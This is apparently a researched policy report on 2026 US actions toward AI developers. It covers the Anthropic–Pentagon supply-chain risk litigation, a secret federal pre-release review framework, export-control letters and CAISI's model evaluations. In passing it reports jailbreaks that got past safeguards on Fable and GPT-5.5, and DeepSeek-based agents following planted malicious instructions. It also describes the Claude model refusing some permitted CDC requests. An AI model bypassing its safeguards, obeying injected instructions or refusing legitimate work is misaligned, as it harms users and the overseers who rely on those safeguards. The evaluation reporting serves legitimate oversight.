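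Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress was thinking of threats such as foreign sabotage, and that the majority had made contractors choose between obeying the secretary and being officially designated a security threat. Her objection is serious because every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the definition as the majority reads it covers all of them. Suppliers must then rely on the rest of the act, which requires the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available. But Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the majority asked only whether his determination was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour.

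### Whether the government punished speech

To win a retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech.

The government argued that it would have seen the same risk, and acted the same way, if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly. It said Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that it acted only when the company refused the term.

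Lin rejected this, partly because of what officials had written. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. Michael wrote in his memo justifying the designation that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the government's record before the dispute became public. She also thought the measures were far too broad for their stated purpose, since a fear of sabotaged military systems does not explain a ban at agencies with no military role.

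MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the D.C. Circuit's majority concluded the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy. Some of the disagreement comes from what each court reviewed. Lin was also judging Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, which are much harder to explain as a contract dispute. The appeals court reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. But Lin also found retaliation in the formal designation she reviewed. Hegseth made that designation and the one the appeals court reviewed on the same day and for the same stated reasons, so the two courts do conflict on whether he was retaliating.

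The two courts also disagreed about procedure. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to answer before the government acted, while the D.C. Circuit thought prompt notice and a chance to object afterwards were enough.

### The case for the Pentagon

The government's central argument is that elected leaders and their appointees, not a supplier, should decide how to fight within the law. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* treats this as a matter of accountability and argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not build itself into military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government at the D.C. Circuit.

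Officials pointed to specific incidents as well:

- Michael swore that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions.
- He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation when speaking to another contractor. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.
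- Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic fixed the problem.

The worry about real-time permission is the most persuasive of these. Terms like "mass surveillance" are not clearly defined, and a commander cannot wait while a company decides whether an operation is allowed. The government also argued that nobody can fully inspect a model, so a supplier that objects to some military uses might train a future version to resist them. Rao made a similar point at the May hearing, calling the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

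Anthropic answered with sworn evidence that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before installing it. The government stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with installed models, so the remaining concern was future versions. Tests can't rule out every hidden fault, but this is true of any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals. Anthropic differed only in having openly said which uses it wanted to prevent. The D.C. Circuit thought this was reason enough to fear that Claude might fail in a critical system, but Lin disagreed.

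### How far a buyer may dictate terms

Neither court doubted that the Pentagon may insist on "all lawful uses" and buy from someone else if a company refuses, and Lin said so explicitly. The judges disagreed about whether the Pentagon may also use a security law to exclude the company from other firms' military work. The government argued that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of products sold by its contractors. Lin replied that existing rules restrict subcontracts with barred companies, and that Michael's memo had not mentioned the problem.

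Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. According to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026), it argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November, and it was still pending two days later. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

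At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but other agencies could use it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to put contractors that rely on Claude at legal risk.

### OpenAI's contract for classified work

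Within hours of Trump's post, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. According to the excerpts and summary OpenAI published at the time, it accepted use for all lawful purposes, and the contract stated that its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud, with its own safety filters and with security-cleared staff involved.

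OpenAI conceded much more on weapons than Anthropic would, because OpenAI's limit depends on rules that the Pentagon can partly rewrite. The two companies' limits on surveillance look closer, although OpenAI's applies only to intentional surveillance and is tied to existing law. Amodei, whose company had just lost the Pentagon as a customer to OpenAI, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked.

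If the Pentagon accepted roughly the same limits from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic, it probably objected to something other than the limits. The weapons clause suggests that it did not accept the same limits, which supports the government's account. The safety filters are harder to reconcile with that account, because they too could stop a model from doing what a military user asks.

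### What the evidence proves about motive

The dates are the strongest evidence. Michael's memo, which contains the government's whole risk analysis, is dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. The only earlier document is a contractor's background report from 26 February, two days after Hegseth made his threat. An analysis written after a decision cannot have caused it, so this explanation fails Collier's "hoop" test. Officials may still have had the same worry earlier without writing it down.

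The reasons also changed under oath. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Continuing to negotiate could make sense if a contract might remove the risk, but the government told Lin that it feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract said.

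Lin drew a similar inference from the threat to invoke the Defense Production Act, reasoning that a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it. This goes slightly too far, because a customer may distrust a supplier and fear it all the more for depending on it. Still, it would be strange for the government to force a company it suspected of sabotage to supply more software.

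Anthropic's public criticism was therefore likely a substantial reason for what happened to it. Lin did not need to find more than that, and the contract dispute could have been another reason. She decided the case on written evidence without a trial, and cites no sworn statement from Trump or Hegseth. In his memo, Amodei blamed the company's failure to support Trump and its support for AI regulation, but Lin reported this claim without ruling on it.

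The record contains less evidence about who persuaded the president. Lin's opinion does not mention David Sacks, and it contains no evidence that a competitor asked for the ban. Its one clue concerns Hegseth, who threatened on 24 February to cut Anthropic off from every other agency, although section 3252 gave him no power to do so. Trump ordered that cutoff three days later. Hegseth either already had the president's support or was confident of getting it, so the plan for a government-wide ban existed before Amodei's public refusal.

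## Federal review of new AI models, from voluntary order to blocked releases

While Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon over its existing models, it announced a new model that it would not release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Criminals and foreign governments could use the same ability to break into computers. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to 11 partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

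Trump signed the June 2026 order eight weeks later, and its contents suggest that Mythos was a large part of the reason. The 2025 action plan had recommended testing models for chemical and biological risks as well as cyberattack, but the order covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities. It also lets chosen partners get a model early to secure infrastructure, an approach Anthropic had just taken with Mythos. Officials could have reacted to Mythos this way without any lobbying.

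In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a repository where developers share models. Semafor reports that pressure on the White House to publish its review rules grew after the breach. The order and the government's two interventions in June came earlier, so the breach does not explain them.

### What the June order says

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a review procedure.

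The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model is a covered frontier model, but must first consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The threshold comes from classified tests, and the government shares the results with developers "as appropriate", so a company may have to ask whether its own product is covered. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told PBS that the order was a step in the right direction, but he was concerned about how vaguely it describes this decision.

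Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners". Many summaries wrongly describe this period as the 30 days before public release. If a developer plans a public release on 1 March, after two weeks of testing by partners, the partners would get the model on 15 February and the government could have it from 16 January, more than six weeks before the public. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last.

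Developers are to "collaborate" with the government in choosing these partners. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Another clause mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users. The order contains no criteria for accepting or rejecting a partner.

It also tells the Treasury to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. If many organisations scan the same software with AI, they will duplicate work and may overwhelm the people who write the repairs. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the scanning, confirm the flaws and decide which repairs come first. The White House announced it as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, without naming the companies involved. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support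 of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a brief by a nonprofit that is suing for records about the review procedure, points out that companies share this information under a 2015 law that protects them from liability. Congress had been extending that law for short periods, most recently to 30 September 2026, and a senior official had admitted that without the law the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

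Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority for a licence, but they can still use another law, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the promise sound broader by leaving out the words "in this section". Tech Policy Press also overstates the clause, reading it as a ban on the "FDA for AI" that some officials had talked about in the spring.

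### The draft Trump dropped in May

Trump was due to sign an earlier version in May. He cancelled the ceremony after technology leaders had assembled at the White House, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*. He said he did not want the federal government to slow innovation. Insiders have given their own accounts of who persuaded him to cancel.

The main change between the two versions was to shorten the government's access from 90 days to 30. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a lobbyist and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called this "a minor win for the tech industry and its advocates, like David Sacks". He thought the order was otherwise substantially the same, and noted that the government would still decide which models were covered.

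The May draft already described the procedure as voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing, so the industry must have objected to something else. Companies probably expected pressure to take part, since they would have had little reason to fight over the length of a review they felt free to skip.

### The letter to Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, ten days after the order, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. According to Protect Democracy's brief, the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic apparently could not sort its users by nationality that quickly, and it disabled both models for everyone.

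Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, gives the company's account of the reason for the directive. The letter contained no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get past the safeguards that stop a model from helping with an attack. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which someone used Fable to find a few minor flaws that were already known. It said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could find them too, and that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

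Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because nobody can yet prevent every jailbreak. This is a good objection to the standard as Anthropic describes it. But the government has not published its evidence, and the company had an interest in playing down the problem, so outsiders can't tell whether officials overreacted.

The letter also came while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, so Commerce may have been punishing the company. The government restricted OpenAI's next model within two weeks, which is some evidence against that. But it treated OpenAI much more gently, making a request before the launch, while Anthropic got a legal order after its launch.

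The government let Mythos 5 return first to a group of "trusted partners" that it has not named. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. He cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "now" implies that something had changed, but he does not explain what in the published part of his statement. Anthropic announced the same day, in a post reproduced by Willison (2026), that it would begin restoring access on 1 July.

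### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while its rival's two models were still offline. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had asked for a limited release, according to The Information. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office, neither of which has the power to license a product. The government had not previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

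The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies, and accounts differ on the government's role in choosing them. OpenAI wrote publicly that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI sent a list. But Quartz (2026) reports that Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also describes the companies as government-approved.

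OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasts it with the order that left Anthropic no choice. Anthropic had chosen a limited release for itself in April, so a limited release alone doesn't prove compulsion, but OpenAI said it was limiting its release because of the government's request. In a blog post quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, it wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend against cyberattacks. Altman told staff that agreeing was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible. He was presumably comparing it with what might happen if OpenAI refused, since the order to Anthropic had come only 12 days earlier.

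The government cleared GPT-5.6 for general release in July, so OpenAI waited at most five weeks. By September the company had also submitted its more powerful Astra model for review. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Altman called the Astra review "productive". It adds that neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place.

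The number of models reviewed is therefore unknown. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 to security professionals who pass the company's own checks, according to its Glasswing page, updated on 6 October. The page does not mention a federal review, but Anthropic may have submitted the model without saying so publicly.

### The framework that nobody outside may read

The review framework was ready by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not publish it. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", an official told reporters for Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August White House staff went through it with invited companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) is based on people briefed on those meetings, and together with the order and some later court papers it gives a rough picture of how a review works:

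1. A developer asks whether a model under development is covered. The framework defines covered models as closed ones (whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks.
2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days. Officials encouraged companies to share versions close to the finished product.
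3. During that time the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.
4. The developer submits a list of customers, and officials clear some of them as trusted partners.
5. The partners receive the model, and the public release follows.

The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". If Axios' sources are right, it could also cover models that the order does not, because the order's threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that helped design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would pose a national-security risk without meeting that threshold.

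Open models are exempt, and the framework explicitly does not apply to them after release. This is consistent with the action plan, which promoted American open models, but it is odd as a security measure because it exempts the releases that are hardest to reverse. Anthropic could switch off Fable within hours, whereas nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that they asked to continue A/B testing during development without government interference. In an A/B test, a developer gives different users different versions of a product to see which works better. The White House accepted the request. Officials would have been unlikely to think of such a narrow, technical point themselves, so this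 is better evidence of influence than the companies' general access to the White House. The public still cannot compare the draft with the final text to see what else changed.

Outsiders could not easily tell whom to ask about the federal review of new models. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from the Office of Senator Schiff, dated 3 August, is addressed to six officials: three cabinet secretaries, the White House chief of staff, the science adviser and the National Cyber Director. It is not addressed to the NSA director, who decides which models are covered.

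### The lawsuit over the records

On 7 August Protect Democracy asked for the texts governing the framework and GOLD EAGLE, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for both. It filed the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to government documents unless an exemption applies. The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. On 1 September the group sued that office, the science office, Commerce and the Treasury, and asked a judge to order a response by the end of the month.

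The brief argues that the records would be useless if they arrived late, because California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones, and investors and customers were making commitments under rules they could not read. It also points out that the June order classifies only the benchmarking method, not the framework.

The science office soon released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest blacked out, except that Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the correspondence. Protect Democracy narrowed its request in a court filing of 15 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month, but that the government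 then declined to produce the key documents.

The refusal came on 30 October in a letter from the cyber director's office, with an index of what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index, which covers 60 pages:

- The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, includes discussion of legal authority between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.
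- Another 28 records, almost all emails to AI companies, identify trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. They date from 25 June to 17 September.

Outsiders can learn more from the index than from the 132 pages. The first email dates from the day before OpenAI began its GPT-5.6 preview, so it probably concerned that model. The government said it drew the partners from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. This fits Altman's description of approval "customer by customer" better than it fits OpenAI's public wording. The last email shows that officials were still clearing partners seven weeks after they finished the framework.

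The government also changed its reasons for secrecy. In August a White House official seemed to concede that the framework was unclassified. In October the government withheld it partly under the exemption for national-security information, which protects only properly classified records, and claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage". Either someone had classified the framework or the official had been imprecise. The government also invoked the 2015 cybersecurity law, commercial confidentiality and the privileges that protect presidential advice and legal counsel. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of early November.

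The only document the government identified on the legal basis for the framework and GOLD EAGLE was the draft order of 24 May. If its search was complete, nobody in those four offices wrote a separate legal justification for the framework. The framework would need one if companies could not refuse to take part, but would hardly need one if it were truly voluntary, because officials may ask a company to cooperate without a statute.

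### Whether the government now licenses AI models

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Under a licensing regime, a company needs permission before it may release a product. This requires someone to decide which products are covered, the power to refuse permission and a penalty for releasing without it. Licensing laws usually also include published criteria and a right of appeal, which protect companies, but a regime can exist without them. The administration has two instruments, each with some of the elements of a licensing regime.

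| Element | Review framework | Export-control letter |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to get permission | None on paper | Yes, for access by foreign nationals |
| Who decides what is covered | NSA director | Commerce Department |
| Power to refuse | None on paper, though officials clear early customers | Yes |
| Penalty for going ahead | None on paper | Fines and prison |
| Published criteria | No | None for the June letter |
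| Right of appeal | None known | Very limited |

For 18 days, the government required a licence, in the strict legal sense, for two models. When Lutnick withdrew the June letter, he wrote that "a license is no longer required" to export them, including to foreigners inside the United States.

Export law restricts access only for foreigners, but Americans lost the models too because Anthropic could not separate the two groups. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A company with a reliable check could comply with a similar letter and keep serving American citizens. The letter would then no longer amount to a ban, but it would still be a serious threat because the company would lose its foreign customers and the foreign engineers who work on the model.

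The legal basis is also uncertain, because using a model over the internet may not count as an export. Protect Democracy claims in its brief that the bureau had never before used export controls to restrict access to a model, citing a complaint that another company, Legion LegalTech, filed against the government on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. If the government can end a dispute by lifting its order, courts may not decide for a long time whether such orders are lawful.

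The order gives nobody the power to block a release, so the framework by itself is not a licensing regime. It works like one, though, if developers believe Commerce will send a letter to any company that declines a review. OpenAI's conduct in June suggests that it took this possibility seriously. But there is no sign that officials made the threat explicitly, and no public case of a model they ultimately refused to clear.

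If a developer released a covered model without review and Commerce did nothing, the framework would look voluntary. No such case is publicly known, but one could have happened unnoticed by outsiders, since companies need not disclose whether they took part. "De facto licensing" fairly describes how the government treated the best closed models of two companies in June and July. The evidence for the months since then is Altman's remark about Astra and an index of emails. The index shows that officials kept approving customers, but not what they would have done if a company had refused.

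The administration denies that it is licensing AI models. When Trump signed the order, the White House posted that "we are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", saying such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. That is true, but a government can license a few products and ignore the rest. The clause disclaiming a licensing requirement is a better defense, but it applies only to section 3 of the order, and Commerce acted under a different law. The administration could more reasonably argue that it asked OpenAI for a short delay, got it and then did what it had agreed to do. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) described the framework in June as voluntary but a possible foundation for more substantial oversight.

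Many of the critics want the government to review models and object mainly to the secrecy. In September more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The free-market R Street Institute and the consumer group Public Citizen, which seldom agree about regulation, both signed it. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that a secret review cannot reassure the public, because outsiders cannot check whether the evaluators were competent or whether a company won approval through political connections.

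The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published test could show attackers which methods work, and a developer that knew the exact threshold might train a model to score just below it. Neither reason applies to the definition of a covered model, the criteria for choosing partners or the steps a company must follow. There is more reason to withhold partners' names, since they come from companies' customer lists. But a partner gets the best available model before its competitors do, and a company that officials reject in secret may never learn that it was considered. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) warns that an administration could use such choices to reward companies it likes.

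In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported giving the government more formal power by letting officials block unsafe releases under a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute. Under such a law, developers could demand reasons for a decision and challenge them in court. They can do little of either now, because the June order creates no rights they can enforce and export law largely shields the Commerce Department from such challenges.

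## The government's own testing of AI models

The June 2026 order has the NSA director decide which models it covers, but the government already had a civilian testing office, CAISI. Biden's officials founded it in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISI cannot stop a model's release, and no law requires companies to submit their models or act on its findings.

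Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to CIO Dive. The new mission was still largely about national security. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattack, biological threats and chemical weapons, and to look for foreign influence in adversaries' AI. Tom's Hardware judged in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that the center's core work had stayed largely the same. The administration renamed it again in autumn 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

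### What an evaluation involves

Evaluators want to know what a model can do and whether its safeguards would prevent misuse. Refusals hide what a model can do, so evaluators measure ability on a version with as many safeguards as possible switched off. They then try to get past the safeguards on the version the public will use. Testers followed this procedure with the American comparison models in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

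Cyber ability is the easiest to measure, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. In one test, a model gets a vulnerable copy of the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the fix, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Another test uses a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours. The network has no defenders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so success shows only that it could break into a small and badly protected system.

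Biological and chemical risks are harder to test because evaluators can't let a model help make a weapon to see whether the weapon works. Instead, they mostly ask the model questions. CAISI's biology test measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. A model could therefore appear dangerous on this test even if its advice is useless.

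A chemistry test that CAISI developed with the company Scale AI comes closer to measuring "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what a person already knows. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the test has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tried it on about 30 models. The models were generally right about half the time, and they usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous. Scale withholds the test data so that developers cannot train models on it. A correct answer doesn't show that a beginner could carry out the procedure in a laboratory.

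An evaluation can also be out of date by the time the model launches. In April 2026 CAISI's UK counterpart, the AI Security Institute, found a way around all of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not verify the final version before OpenAI released it.

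### The reports on Chinese models

Under the 2025 action plan, CAISI was to publish, "as appropriate", its findings on Chinese censorship and propaganda. CAISI's main reports under Trump have been about Chinese models, with American models included for comparison.

| Published | Model | Main capability result | Censorship result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | Four times as many misleading party narratives as US models |
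| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Best Chinese model so far, but behind leading US models | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the US frontier | None |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to a US model from December 2025 | None |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3, tested with the UK institute | Reached step 17 of 32 in the simulated network, against 28.5 for the best US models | None (cyber tests only) |

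The largest gaps in the first report concerned security. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

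CAISI uses a method from school examinations to turn many test scores into a lag in months. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. A model's chance of success at a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), so it has an even chance when the task's difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

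CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro about 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. The eight-month lag comes from comparing DeepSeek's model with GPT-5, which performed much like it and was about eight months old.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, because CAISI's chart showed China falling further behind while an independent index showed a steady gap. The choice of tests affects the result, since DeepSeek's model was only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report. But CAISI says it committed to its tests before it saw the results, and two of the nine were not public, which makes them harder to train for.

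CAISI has also published results that were awkward for the administration, which an office producing propaganda would probably have left out. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but in May 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven tests. In July it put GLM-5.2 about six months behind the American frontier overall and only four months behind in cyber ability.

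### Agreements with all five leading developers

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had made similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and had since renegotiated them to reflect Trump's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. All five leading American developers were now taking part. The Commerce Department said CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

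Quality is hard to judge from that number because the public has seen only a handful of the results. The documents that developers publish with their models offer some indirect evidence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that the documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had discovered and none that CAISI had. CAISI may have reported flaws privately, but if it found important ones, it is odd that neither company mentioned them.

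Money probably explains part of the difference. Congress gave CAISI $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts this at about one eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer also counts a loan from a federal technology fund, which raises CAISI's total this year to about $15 million. It reports that the UK institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both ratios imply a UK budget of $80 million to $90 million.

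Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", because the people it needs can earn far more in industry. A bill that the committee had approved unanimously would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

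### Two directors gone and a halt to publishing

In April 2026 CAISI hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as its director. Burns had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the job, but the White House forced him out after four days. Officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was then suing the government over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist the company.

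Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna cites reports that the White House ousted both men (Khanna, 2026), but the evidence is much stronger for Burns than for Fall. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting head of CAISI since Fall left.

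White House officials also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of the new agreements, but the contracting news site OrangeSlices had already reposted it. In June, the week after Trump signed his order, administration officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that CAISI kept testing models internally.

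In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with Commerce. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage CAISI. If so, Cairncross already had some authority over the office when he told it to stop publishing. But Commerce had an interest in saying it had invited the two men rather than lost control of the office.

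Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff were reporting informally to a White House office by November. Critics fear that political staff could now soften findings to please technology companies. Others think CAISI might gain influence and money by being closer to the president.

### American testers first

The White House has also affected which models the UK institute can test. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving the institute access beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out. Later that month, Cairncross's office reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share Claude Opus 5.5 and two new GPT-6 models with foreign partners until American officials had tested them. The companies launched all three on 22 September.

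ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior US official, who justified the policy by saying "they're American companies" and said it had applied to every new frontier model. But the British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so either the policy had exceptions or the institute had tested the model second. Testing second would do little harm if companies left time for it before the launch.

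If developers don't give the British institute access to a model before release, it can still test the public version, but it finds problems after users already have the model. The developers also miss out on early testing by a group with a better public record of finding flaws than CAISI. The two institutes still cooperate on foreign models; for example, they produced a joint report on Kimi K3.

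### Whether the security agencies took over or silenced a public check

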